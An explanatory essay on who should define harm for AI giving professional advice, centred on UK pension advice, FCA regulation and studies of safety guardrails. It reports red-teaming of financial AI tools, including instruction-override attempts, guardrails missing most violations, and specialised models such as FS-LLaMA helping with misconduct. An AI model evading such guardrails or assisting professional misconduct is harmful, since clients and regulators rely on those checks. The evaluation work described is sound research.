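# Who should define harm for AI used in regulated professions

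## What does it mean to define harm for an AI system that does professional work?

Members of a regulated profession, such as financial advisers, brokers, lawyers and doctors, need a licence or authorisation and answer to a body that can discipline them. They owe their clients more than honesty. A financial adviser, for instance, may recommend only what suits the client. AI systems now do part of this work, both inside licensed firms and directly for the public. Someone has to define which of their outputs count as harmful, in terms that a regulator can enforce and an engineer can use to train a model. The candidates are existing professional regulators, industry consortia, the companies that build the models, and new public agencies for AI.

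In a hypothetical case, a 59-year-old man with £180,000 in a pension asks a general-purpose chatbot whether to move all of it into a single global share fund. The chatbot replies fluently, politely and correctly that the fund is cheap and holds shares in more than a thousand companies, and that shares have returned more than bonds over long periods but can fall in value. It then recommends the move without asking about his plans or other savings. He has no other savings, and he plans to stop work in two years and live on the pension.

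People do ask chatbots such questions. Yonder/FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, an April 2026 survey of 5,026 UK consumers for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, found that around a third of those shopping for pensions or investments had used AI to help. Corporate Adviser's *FCA*, a trade-press account of the findings, puts the pension figure at 29%, but only 5% of respondents had looked for pension advice, so that figure rests on about 250 people. Of all those who used AI to shop for a financial product, 58% had asked it to suggest what they should do. In MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?*, the financial planner David Horowitz says a chatbot lacks information about the user's goals, tax position, time horizon and feelings about risk. His complaint differs from that of the consumer group Which?, whose test of six AI tools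 found factual mistakes of a kind the pension answer does not contain.

### Injury, breach, hazard and risk

Suppose the man follows the recommendation and loses £54,000 when the fund falls by 30% before he retires. That loss is an injury, meaning actual damage to someone, which is what most people mean by harm. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines harm as damage to third parties that results from the use of an AI or automated system, and distinguishes it from causes and risks.

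Now suppose that the fund rises by 20%. The man is £36,000 better off and nobody has suffered an injury. Yet a human adviser who made the same recommendation without asking when the man meant to retire would have broken a duty to him. This is a breach, and it depends on how the adviser worked and what the adviser knew at the time, not on how the market moved later.

General definitions of AI harm mostly leave out this second case. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, a paper for the OECD, define an "AI incident" as an event that leads to certain kinds of actual harm. The only breaches of law they include are of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. They count financial loss separately, as harm to property. Under this definition the man's £54,000 loss is an incident, but the same advice in a rising market is not, although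 a regulator could discipline an adviser for it. Abercrombie and colleagues ask their annotators to mark a harm as actual only where published reports state that it happened, and unsuitable advice that turns out well will rarely produce a report.

A hazard is whatever makes injury likely, and here it is the missing question about retirement. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains the OECD's distinction between incidents and hazards with a car: the crash is the incident and running the red light is the hazard. Running a red light is also an offence, and this overlap is common because lawmakers often write duties to forbid hazards. But a breach can involve little hazard, as when an adviser hides a commission but recommends the right fund for the client. The chatbot's answer is the opposite case, a hazard that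 may not be a breach. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, the regulator's remit does not cover general-purpose chatbots, though it probably does cover tools set up to give financial advice. The same paragraphs could therefore be a breach if they came from an authorised firm's tool but not if they came from a chatbot. Not everyone accepts this reading of the regulatory perimeter, the legal line between activities that need authorisation and those that do not. *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (Fatchett, 2026) argues that the reading deserves serious scrutiny.

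Risk combines how likely an injury is with how bad it would be. In the simplest form,

risk = probability × severity.

If the fund has a one in ten chance of being 30% lower when the man retires (a figure chosen only for illustration), the risk from that outcome is 0.1 × £54,000, or £5,400. For a woman of 30 with the same pot, the fund would have decades to recover, so the severity of the fall is far lower, even if the chatbot sends her an identical answer. The risk therefore can't be determined from the text alone. Gehrmann and colleagues argue more generally that studying a model in isolation can identify hazards, but quantifying risk requires studying it in use, with its actual users.

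The formula also does not show whether losses happen together, which matters more for AI than for human advisers. If 10,000 people in the man's position take the same advice, the expected loss is £54 million. But because they all hold the same fund, they face a one in ten chance of losing £540 million together. Ten thousand clients of many different advisers would hold different investments, and gains would offset some of the losses. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance commissioned by the FCA's board, warns of this kind of herding where many firms rely on similar models.

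A definition must also specify whose injury counts. Gehrmann and colleagues, most of whom work at the financial technology company Bloomberg, give customer harm, regulatory enforcement and civil litigation as examples of harms, and breach of confidentiality as an example of a hazard. This distinction makes sense for a firm, because the breach leads to the fine. The client would more naturally call the breach itself the wrong. A firm that measured harm only by fines and lawsuits could record the pension advice as harmless if the man never complained.

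### Why professions have regulators

Clients usually cannot judge the quality of professional work, even after they have paid for it. Economists call such services credence goods because buyers have to take their quality on trust. A saver whose pension fund falls cannot easily tell bad advice from bad luck. Clients also depend on the work, because a saver has only one pension and one retirement date, a patient one body, and a defendant one trial. States respond by licensing practitioners, imposing duties on them, and giving clients somewhere to complain.

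Many people assume that these protections still apply when they use a chatbot. In the Yonder/FCA survey, only 40% knew that they would have no formal recourse after acting on investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool. Among those who already used AI for personal finance, 41% picked at least one form of redress that does not exist, compared with 21% of the whole sample.

Most respondents who used AI to choose a financial product compared its advice with other sources, and fewer than a quarter simply followed it. This is somewhat reassuring about false statements but much less so about unsuitable advice, because checking would confirm every fact in the pension answer. The problem is that the fund does not suit the man, and to notice that, he would need roughly the knowledge he would have gone to an adviser for.

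A definition of harm can also be too broad. Mills reports that only about 9% of UK consumers use traditional regulated advice, and that £300 billion sits in accounts paying low interest. For many people, the alternative to a chatbot is no advice. A definition so broad that a model refuses to discuss pensions would prevent some harms but leave others in place, and the remaining harms would be much harder to count.

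### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule fixes the content of a duty in advance, so that a clerk or a computer can check compliance. A standard names an aim and leaves a court or regulator to decide afterwards whether the conduct met it. Financial regulation uses both. Gehrmann and colleagues describe data privacy laws as often prescriptive, with tight deadlines, while a US investment adviser's duty to serve the client's best interest applies at all times and has no checklist. Two of the UK's main instruments are also standards. Senior managers of financial firms must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in their area, and the Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

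A rule for the pension case might require a chatbot to ask for the client's retirement date before recommending a fund. A short program could check compliance across a million conversations, but a chatbot could ask for the date, ignore the answer and still comply. That would violate the best-interest standard, but a competent person would have to read the conversation carefully to detect it.

This is tolerable in ordinary supervision because a regulator applies a standard to a small number of cases, often years later, with the whole file available. A developer training a model, however, needs verdicts on many thousands of answers before clients use the model. Anyone who trains a model on a standard must therefore turn it into something that graders can apply quickly and consistently, and each step in that conversion makes it more like a rule.

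Regulated firms face similar pressure. Mills found that none of them wanted to change the system of personal accountability for senior managers, but that clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps could give them more confidence to adopt autonomous AI. Mills still defends the outcomes-based approach, arguing that it was designed to adapt as business models change. Both positions are reasonable, because the Consumer Duty's loose wording lets it cover tools its drafters never pictured but also leaves firms unsure whether their tools comply.

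### Where a definition takes effect

Writing a definition down changes nothing until it takes effect somewhere. There are six places where it can.

| Place | Who controls it | What the definition looks like there |
|---|---|---|
| Statute or professional code | Legislature, finance ministry, professional regulator | A duty or prohibition, with penalties |
| Deployer's policy | The firm or professional that uses the model with clients | Permitted tasks, questions the tool must ask, human sign-off |
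| Behaviour specification | Model developer | A written account of how the model should act, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution |
| Training data and reward | Model developer | Example answers, and scores that training pushes the model to raise |
| Guardrail | Developer or deployer | A separate model or filter that flags forbidden inputs or outputs |
| Monitoring after release | Developer and deployer; the regulator, for firms it supervises | Logs, complaints, samples of real conversations |

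No party controls all six. A legislature can create a duty but cannot adjust the numbers inside a model that determine how it answers. A deployer can narrow the tasks and add a guardrail, though off-the-shelf guardrails missed most of the financial content risks that Gehrmann and colleagues tested them on. The deployer also usually rents the model from a developer and has little say over how the developer trained it.

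Despite this division of control, the deployer is legally responsible for behaviour that was largely settled in another company's training run. In November 2026 the FCA reminded firms using agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions as well as answer questions, that the obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Mills expects accountability to become harder to trace as firms rely more on model providers. The UK Treasury can place critical suppliers under direct oversight by the financial regulators if their failure or disruption could threaten the financial system, but that is a different problem from unsuitable advice given by a model that is running normally.

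The man with the pension is in an even stranger position, because there is no deployer between him and the developer. If the FCA's reading of its regulatory perimeter is right, a financial adviser's duties do not apply either, though general consumer law may. A single company, the developer, then controls everything else in the table (the specification, the training, the guardrail and most of the monitoring).

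### The candidates and the tests

A professional regulator, such as the FCA, the US Securities and Exchange Commission or a state bar, already defines misconduct for its profession and can punish it. An industry consortium is a group of firms that agree on shared definitions or tests. For example, MLCommons publishes a list of hazards for open-ended chatbots. Model developers write behaviour specifications and train their models on them, so they define harm in practice even if nobody has asked them to. A new AI agency would be a public body with powers over AI models in every sector, including finance.

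Six tests help to compare them. Legal authority is the power to bind others and penalise them. The FCA has it inside the regulatory perimeter, but the Treasury sets that perimeter and the FCA can only recommend changes. Outside it, the FCA has to rely on persuasion, as when it called on AI providers to go further in protecting consumers (Grice, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, 2026). Knowledge of the profession is a separate test. It took a financial planner to list what the chatbot had failed to find out, and Gehrmann and colleagues hold that technologists must work with subject experts to identify hazards at all.

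Reach over the model means being able to change the specification, the training data or the reward. A definer without reach depends on someone else to build the definition into the model faithfully. A definer with reach tends not to be independent of those who profit, since the companies that can change a model also sell it. Abercrombie and colleagues observe that harm taxonomies (lists of named harms with definitions) tend to reflect the goals and biases of their creators. The Bloomberg paper partly supports this, since it builds its taxonomy around investment firms, brokers and technology vendors, and includes retail clients only as people to whom these parties owe duties. Abercrombie and colleagues took no money from companies or governments. They relied on volunteers, and they concede that the hundreds of hours the work took may not be sustainable.

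How quickly a definition of harm can be revised matters because the models change so fast. Mills counted more than 20 frontier models (the most capable available) released between late 2025, when the review began, and its publication in July 2026. Rathi (2026), speaking as the FCA's chief executive in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, accepts that AI evolves faster than traditional regulation. But if the definition changes with every release, nobody can tell whether this year's model does less harm than last year's.

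The last test is precision: whether different people who apply the definition to the same answer reach the same verdict. If they do not, training rewards the model for matching whichever grader it happened to get. Abercrombie and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, a score that compares the disagreement observed among annotators with the disagreement that chance alone would produce:

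α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. Suppose two compliance officers each sort 100 pension answers into suitable and unsuitable, use each label half the time, and differ on 20 answers. If they had labelled at random, they would have differed on about 50, so alpha is roughly 1 − 0.2/0.5, or 0.6. The working group behind the taxonomy made more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents over nine rounds, rewriting definitions where people diverged, and still expects that alpha will probably never reach 1. A high alpha also doesn't show that the definition is good. Two graders would almost always agree on whether an answer contains a risk warning, but that test would have passed the answer about the pension, which contained one.

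## Do general-purpose definitions of harm catch professional misconduct?

General-purpose definitions of harm catch professional misconduct when it looks like an ordinary crime, such as fraud, but mostly miss it when it only breaches a professional duty. Developers of guardrails usually start from harms that any member of the public would recognise, such as violence, hate speech and illegal weapons. Those categories don't cover a broker's chatbot that tells one client what another is about to sell, even though this breaches the broker's duty of confidentiality.

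Gehrmann and colleagues measured this gap at Bloomberg, using their taxonomy for financial firms. They collected thousands of attempts to make financial AI tools misbehave and counted how many were caught by four openly available guardrails.

### A taxonomy built from duties

The Bloomberg team began with the duties that three kinds of company owe to others. Buy-side firms, such as pension funds and wealth managers, invest money or advise people who do. In the US, an investment adviser owes clients a fiduciary duty of care and loyalty. Sell-side firms, such as brokers and market makers, arrange trades. US brokers must act in a retail client's best interest, though not as full fiduciaries. They owe institutional clients only a looser duty of suitability. Technology vendors supply both sides with data and software. Financial regulators have historically not supervised vendors directly, but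 a vendor that acts like a broker or an adviser may come under the same rules.

These duties concern how firms handle information, communicate with clients and invest. Each of these areas produced a category that general lists lack:

- **Confidential disclosure** covers leaks of sensitive, non-public information. One sample input asks which unannounced products a company will release next year.
- **Financial services impartiality** covers advice to buy, sell or hold, price forecasts, ratings, and suggestions of brokers or trading partners.
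- **Financial services misconduct** covers use of non-public information, coordination between traders, market abuse and bribery.

The other eleven categories include discrimination, offensive language, and two placeholders for rules specific to a country or product.

The impartiality category is further from an adviser's duty than its name suggests. One of its sample violations is an answer that recommends starting with a diversified portfolio of low-cost index funds, which many advisers would call sensible. The answer is a problem for a vendor or broker because a firm whose tool gives it may have become a provider of financial advice by accident, but advice is a wealth manager's core business. The category therefore detects whether a tool gives advice, not whether the advice fits the client. It would flag the chatbot's answer to the 59-year-old with the pension, but it would also flag a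 good answer to the same question. A wealth manager would have to switch it off, and no other named category covers unsuitable advice. The general list from MLCommons allows financial advice if it comes with a disclaimer.

### What the guardrails caught

The data came from four red-teaming events, in which people try to make a system produce something it should not. The systems answered open-ended financial questions using news and company filings, and the participants had backgrounds in security, AI engineering and finance. The events produced 10,400 inputs and 7,340 outputs, and 5,898 of the inputs and 772 of the outputs violated the taxonomy. Most items were labelled by majority vote among at least three trained annotators, but two subject experts labelled 2,337 items using only the taxonomy. Experts also wrote 649 ordinary business queries that no guardrail should flag.

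The team ran each guardrail in a default form, which used the developer's own list of harms, and an expanded form, which added descriptions of the financial categories to the prompt. The table shows the share of inputs flagged in each form, with the default first. A flag counts even if the guardrail named the wrong category.

| Inputs | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 3 | AEGIS | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
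| All unsafe inputs | 7% → 2% | 22% → 23% | 17% → 22% | 10% → 35% |
| Confidential disclosure | 1% → 2% | 14% → 15% | 4% → 8% | 1% → 24% |
| Impartiality | 1% → 1% | 32% → 35% | 5% → 16% | 0% → 73% |
| Misconduct | 23% → 19% | 37% → 43% | 43% → 56% | 16% → 55% |
| Ordinary business queries | 0% → 0% | 0.2% → 5.2% | 0.5% → 0.8% | 0% → 32.8% |

By default, all four guardrails did better on misconduct than on the other two financial categories, probably because bribery and market abuse resemble crimes they already covered. They missed subtler requests, and none caught a question about how to keep a breach of environmental or social standards out of a quarterly disclosure. Adding the financial categories to the prompt helped ShieldGemma most, but it then flagged almost a third of ordinary business requests.

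Results were worse on the tools' answers, which a client would act on. Default recall, the share of unsafe answers flagged, was between 1% and 12%. ShieldGemma's expanded form reached 25%, but only 18% of the answers it flagged were unsafe.

Missing categories are only part of the explanation. The guardrails also did badly on violence, weapons, drugs and similar topics, which their developers had trained them to detect. Researchers usually report such results as F1, which combines precision and recall:

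F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Llama Guard 3 scored 0.34 on these topics, compared with 0.94 on its developer's own test. ShieldGemma scored 0.55 compared with 0.83, and AEGIS 0.58 compared with 0.76. Gehrmann and colleagues concede that their definition of the category differs somewhat from the developers', but say this does not explain most of the drop.

The overall recall figures are a somewhat unfair measure of the guardrails because 1,687 of the unsafe inputs are attempts to override a system's instructions, and the team did not use the separate tool Meta publishes for these. The results for the financial categories are better evidence, but they still reflect one firm's view of harm, and that firm, Bloomberg, is a vendor for which any advice is a risk. The guardrails date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones now exist. The taxonomy also covers only what is visible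 in the text, so the scores could not measure the danger of herding.

### The cost of false alarms

Raising recall is easy if false alarms don't matter, since a guardrail that flags everything misses nothing. How much they matter depends on how rare the bad queries are. If *p* is the share of queries that are bad, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of innocent queries that a guardrail flags, then

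innocent queries blocked per bad one caught = *f* × (1 − *p*) ÷ (*r* × *p*).

Gehrmann and colleagues give an example in which 0.01% of queries are malicious and the guardrail flags 1% of innocent ones. In a million queries, even a guardrail that catches all 100 malicious ones also blocks 9,999 innocent ones, or about 100 for each malicious query caught. ShieldGemma's expanded form, with its recall of 35% and false-alarm rate of 32.8%, would block about 9,400 innocent queries for each malicious one caught.

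A sample of 649 ordinary queries is also too small to show that a guardrail is good enough. A guardrail that raises no false alarms on 649 queries could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 0.5%. At that rate, ShieldGemma's default form, which caught 10% of unsafe inputs, would still block up to about 460 ordinary queries for each malicious one it caught. A firm could send flagged queries to a human reviewer instead of blocking them, but it would have to pay for the reviews.

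This arithmetic applies to rare misconduct, such as fishing for inside information, but requests for advice are common. If one query in ten asks for a recommendation, a guardrail with perfect recall and a 1% false-alarm rate blocks only one innocent query for every eleven requests it catches. False alarms are a minor problem in this case, and the harder decision is whether to refuse everyone who asks for a recommendation.

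### Newer guardrails and explicit violations

Later tests are more encouraging. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrails on more than 100,000 examples from eight domains, including finance and law. They extracted rules from official documents, such as guidance from state bars and from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers. They then used language models with few restrictions to write examples that broke each rule and to rewrite each example as a harmless text on the same topic. IBM's small Granite Guardian model caught 86% of the violations in finance and 74% in law. Llama Guard 4, the newest Meta guardrail tested, caught 61% and 66%. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none in finance and almost none in law.

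In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), working partly at the Korean bank KakaoBank, focused on harm hidden in jargon. One example is a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts", which in finance are reductions applied to an asset's value to allow for risk. They trained a guardrail on finance, medicine and law and tested it on 2,275 items. In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a language model and three senior experts to derive 35 kinds of violation from 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents, then trained a guardrail on them. The table gives F1 scores for finance, multiplied by 100. The last two columns cover only users' requests.

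| Guardrail or model | Kang and colleagues | Choi and colleagues | Dou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 0 | 6 | not tested |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 2 | 2 | not tested |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50 | 74 | 24 |
| WildGuard | 87 | 85 | not tested |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 90 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | not tested | not tested | 74 |
| Guardrail trained for the test | none | 94 | 90 |

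For explicit requests to break a financial rule, the gap has narrowed considerably, at least for a firm that picks or trains the right guardrail. The choice matters because Llama Guard 3 scores from 24 to 74 depending on who wrote the test. General-purpose training can also be quite effective. When Choi and colleagues removed the specialist examples from their training data, the score across the three professions fell from 93.3 to 85.3 on requests, but only from 92.7 to 92.0 on answers.

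The scores in the last column are inflated because 73% of the requests in that test are violations. A guardrail that flagged every request would score about 84, well above GPT-5.1. Only 31% of the answers are violations, so flagging every answer would score about 47. GPT-5.1 scored 64 on answers and the purpose-trained guardrail scored 85, which is stronger evidence that the training worked. None of the three teams built a sample of ordinary business queries like Bloomberg's, so their scores are little help in estimating how often a guardrail would interrupt normal work.

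A model can also refuse to help with misconduct without any guardrail. In *TRIDENT*, Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,635 requests that violate the professional codes of US lawyers and doctors or of the CFA Institute, a body for investment professionals. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly refused. Several models that developers had specialised in finance or law often complied, so specialist knowledge evidently did not ensure that a model would follow the profession's ethics. One of these models, FS-LLaMA, offered tips when asked how to show clients only the profitable years.

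### Giving a guardrail the rules to read

If a guardrail could apply any policy placed in its prompt, a professional regulator could supply the definition of harm without anyone retraining the model. Bloomberg's expanded prompts were an early attempt at this. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested the approach in *SafePyramid* with the leading models of spring 2026. They paired 1,000 conversations, some involving specialised advice, with written policies and asked each model to list every rule the conversation broke.

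When a policy had about 16 independent rules, GPT-5.5 in 54.0% of cases listed exactly the rules that had been broken. This fell to 35.3% when the policy also contained exceptions and conditions, and to 12.9% when the researchers rewrote the policy in invented terms so that the model could not rely on what it already knew. An exact match is a strict test, because a typical conversation broke five to seven rules. But professional rules also contain many exceptions and conditions, such as the different duties that a US broker owes to retail and institutional clients. A common error was to wrongly apply an exception because a phrase resembled it.

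How a policy was organised greatly affected the accuracy of smaller guardrails. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, which takes written policies, got the exact list in 2.0% of cases with exceptions. When Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time and set out the relevant context beforehand, it got the list right in 42.3%. Whoever writes a definition can therefore make it much easier to apply, though checking each rule separately takes more computation.

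A correct verdict doesn't prove that the guardrail followed the policy. *LPG* (2026) tested this by deleting only the rules that a conversation had broken, so that the right verdict became "safe". DynaGuard, a guardrail built for custom policies, changed its verdict in just 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. If a regulator repealed a rule, some guardrails could therefore continue to enforce it.

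Training a model on the specific policy works better. Mazza and Levi (2026) found in *BARRED* that small models trained on synthetic examples of a custom policy beat larger general ones. Dou and colleagues adapted their guardrail to ten unfamiliar policy documents and raised its F1 from 68 to 94. All 100 test queries were violations, so it caught 88 of them instead of 52, but the test could not show whether false alarms also rose. The gains may also be smaller outside the training domain. In *UniGuard* (2026), training on added policies raised the score from 64.8 to 70.3 on a test from the same domain, but much less on two other tests. Whoever defines harm may therefore have to pay for retraining each time they change the rules.

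### Innocent questions with bad answers

The man with the pension asked an acceptable question and got an unacceptable answer. The newer tests contain few cases like his. Every request in Hui and colleagues' test is improper, so refusing is always right. Only 2.9% of the question-answer pairs in Dou and colleagues' data, about 30, combine an acceptable question with an unacceptable answer. Dou and colleagues also limited the last stage of their training to questions, partly because they had no reliable way to label new answers automatically.

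The tests also tend to leave out disputed cases. Hui and colleagues kept only requests and model answers on which all three experts agreed, and Dou and colleagues dropped 30 pairs that their experts could not settle. This gives cleaner labels, but competent advisers can disagree about whether a fund suits a particular saver, and such cases are the most likely to be excluded before anyone tests a guardrail on them.

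## What can existing professional regulators define, and where does their authority stop?

Professional regulators routinely decide disputed cases. If an authorised firm's tool had told the 59-year-old to move his whole pension into one share fund, the FCA's existing definition of harm would have covered the answer. The FCA could penalise the firm, and the man could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can award compensation. As the FCA interprets the limits of its authority, none of this applies to the general-purpose chatbot he used.

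### From a principle to a case

The FCA's definition starts with the broad requirement of good outcomes in its Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023. Three more specific obligations require firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. The FCA judges outcomes in four areas: products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and consumer support.

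A fall in share prices just before retirement is foreseeable, so a firm that gave the pension answer would struggle to defend it if the fund fell. If the fund rose, the detailed rules in the FCA Handbook would matter more, because they require an adviser to find out about the client before recommending anything. The Handbook has separate rules of this kind for investments, mortgages and debt advice.

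Guidance sits below the rules and explains how the FCA interprets them, and cases sit below guidance. In 2017 and 2018, thousands of steelworkers transferred out of the British Steel Pension Scheme, often on a financial adviser's recommendation. The FCA later reviewed the advice files, found nearly half of the advice unsuitable, and in November 2022 announced a scheme to compensate the clients. The case showed advisers much more concretely what unsuitable transfer advice looks like, but about five years after most of the clients had transferred.

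The FCA has chosen to apply this structure to AI, and says on its AI page that it plans no extra regulations for the technology. It describes its approach there as principles-based and prefers flexibility to detailed rules. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, a response that draws on large banks, investment platforms and insurers, asks for "targeted clarity" about existing frameworks.

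The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from the regulator's supervision, its talks with industry, and its AI Lab, where firms test their systems. The examples cover testing results across customer groups, assigning responsibility and preparing for disruptions, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reports that by the end of November the FCA was also setting out good and poor practice for AI agents, which it wants to operate within clear limits.

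Examples are the quickest layer to revise because they add no new requirements, but that also makes them weak. Ignoring an example is not itself a breach, so the FCA must show that the firm also broke an underlying duty. The October examples also mostly describe how to manage an AI tool well. An engineer training a model to give suitable pension answers would find little in them about what such an answer contains.

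### Who answers for a model the firm did not build

The UK attaches these duties to individuals as well as firms. Under the Senior Managers Regime, the source of the "reasonable steps" standard, the FCA approves the people who run a firm's main areas, and a formal document records each person's responsibilities. Mills argues that personal accountability could restrain firms in a technological arms race, where they might otherwise treat fines as a cost of growing quickly.

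In its November 2026 statement on agentic AI, the FCA said it expects firms to show that they understand how autonomous a system is, what risks it creates, and what controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that this applies equally to systems built in-house and those supplied by a third party.

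Suppose a wealth management firm rents a model and configures it to ask every client about retirement. The developer then updates the model, and it starts skipping the question when a client seems hurried. The firm has changed nothing, but it is now giving unsuitable advice, and one of its senior managers is accountable for it. That manager cannot retrain the model and can only repeat a set of test conversations after every update, add a guardrail, or stop using the tool. Each of these requires the firm to write its own working definition of a bad answer, so in practice the FCA leaves much of the defining to the firms it supervises.

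This gives firms a strong incentive to demand better models from developers. The largest banks may have the bargaining power to get them, but a small advice firm has almost none, despite having the same liability. Mills accepts that firms remain accountable even for model behaviour outside their direct control.

Mills sets out five stages of autonomy and judges how well each part of UK regulation would cope. The table condenses his assessment of four of them. The assessment is his own judgement, informed by 140 written submissions and many meetings.

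| What the AI does | Senior managers' accountability | Consumer Duty | Line between advice and guidance | Perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves as a tool | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Works alongside a person | Works | Works | Works | Harder to apply |
| Recommends, and a person decides | Works | Works | Harder to apply | Pressure emerging |
| Prepares actions for a person to authorise | Harder to apply | Harder to apply | Under pressure | Under pressure |
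| Acts within limits while a person monitors | Under pressure | Under pressure | May no longer fit | May no longer fit |

The chatbot that answered the pension question is at the third stage. According to Mills, the duties still work at this stage, and the problem is the boundary that determines who owes them. More autonomous systems would strain the duties too. A customer who consents once may not understand the thousands of small decisions an agent makes afterwards, and may lose money before noticing.

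Agents can also work for the customer. The FCA asks firms to consider how they would recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has authorised it to do, and whether to accept payments it instructs. Consumers can require an agent to seek approval for each transaction or let it act within preset limits (Business Quarter, *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI*, 2026). The definition of harm therefore depends partly on the customer, because a transaction that one customer authorised may exceed the limits another set.

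### Activities inside and outside the perimeter

Parliament and the Treasury decide which activities need the FCA's authorisation. A company falls within this perimeter if it carries on a specified activity, such as giving advice or arranging a deal, in relation to a specified product, and does so "by way of business". Mills explains this as continuously and for commercial purposes. Neither the technology nor the type of company matters, so a bank, a software company and a dentist would all need permission to give regulated investment advice.

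A chatbot developer may charge a subscription, and its chatbot answers questions about pensions all day, so it is not obvious why the developer falls outside this test. The developer can reply that its business is providing a general tool, which some people happen to use for financial questions. The FCA's distinction between general-purpose chatbots and tools set up to give advice depends on what a tool is for. In November, however, the FCA told technology providers to assess what their agents actually do, and warned that calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation. These two positions suggest different answers for a chatbot that nobody built to give financial advice but that gives it every day. Even Fatchett, a solicitor who disputes the FCA's reading, concedes that there are "genuine legal complications".

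A software update can also change whether an application falls inside the regulatory perimeter. Business Quarter gives the example of one that begins by presenting financial information and later gains functions that bring it inside. If the chatbot could carry out the pension transfer as well as recommend it, its developer might need authorisation for arranging the deal, even if the wording of the recommendation stayed the same.

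Some financial law applies outside the perimeter. The UK ban on market manipulation covers anyone who trades, authorised or not. An unauthorised business also generally cannot promote investments unless an authorised firm approves the promotion. General consumer law may offer a remedy, although Mills cites a 2025 Law Commission paper that found the effectiveness of that law could depend on the context. But the duties a client would most want from an adviser, loyalty and suitability, do not apply outside the perimeter.

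Many people would not notice the difference. Mills, citing the Yonder survey of people with everyday bank accounts, reports that about 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. In a separate FCA survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who invested or were thinking about it, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. The less experienced investors in that survey are presumably the least able to recognise an unsuitable recommendation, and about 80% of them had used AI to help them invest.

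### Advice, guidance and targeted support

Within the perimeter, the rules also distinguish advice from guidance. Regulated advice is a personal recommendation that takes account of someone's circumstances. Guidance gives information or narrows the options without making a recommendation. Targeted support, a newer category, falls between the two. It lets authorised firms with the right permission make recommendations to groups of people with shared characteristics. The invented examples below show how each might sound to the man with the pension.

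| Kind of help | What the man might hear | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Shares can fall sharply, and many people hold fewer of them as they approach retirement. | Nothing about him |
| Targeted support | People within five years of retirement who hold only shares could consider this mixed fund. | Features he shares with a group |
| Regulated advice | You have no other savings and will need this money in two years, so you should not move it all into shares. | His own circumstances |

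This system works fairly well when firms can decide in advance which kind of help to offer. A leaflet is guidance, and a meeting with an adviser is usually advice. But a chatbot conversation can begin as guidance and become a personal recommendation a few messages later, once the user has mentioned their age, pot and plans. Albu notes that the FCA considers authorisation a complex question when language models rely on personalised context.

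Regulated firms told Mills that they cannot offer the personalised support that unregulated AI platforms already provide. A bank with permission only for targeted support must address a customer as a member of a group, while a chatbot can use everything the customer tells it.

The line may discourage better answers. The pension answer was bad because the chatbot did not ask about retirement or other savings, but each question it asks makes its answer more personal and so more like regulated advice. Developers have little to fear from this as long as the FCA treats general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit. But if the FCA moved towards regulating personal recommendations, a cautious developer might train its model to ask fewer questions and give everyone the same general answer. That would reduce the developer's legal risk without necessarily helping the man. Any change to the perimeter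 would therefore need to include a definition of a good personal answer, as well as a penalty for giving one without permission.

### Mills's proposals and the FCA's reply

In his July 2026 report, Mills recommended that the FCA review general-purpose models outside the regulatory perimeter within three to six months. The review would examine how people use them, what harm results, and how the tests for advice, promotion and "by way of business" apply to a continuous conversation. The FCA would then amend its guidance, ask the government to change the perimeter, or leave things as they are.

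Mills also proposed stronger powers for the longer term. He suggested that the FCA consider asking for more direct powers under the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury bring a specific activity under FCA rules without making every company that does it seek full authorisation. This regime looks like a good fit for the problem. The Treasury could, for example, designate personal recommendations about pensions by AI systems, and the FCA could write rules for those answers without having to supervise the rest of a developer's business. Mills also suggested that the FCA consider asking for powers under the consumer and digital markets law that the UK's competition authority now enforces. His other suggestion was to broaden the regime for critical suppliers, which is limited to systemic problems.

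International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review* reports that industry bodies welcomed the proposals. The lawyer Jonathan Herbst pointed out that Mills was not seeking an immediate crackdown on large technology companies.

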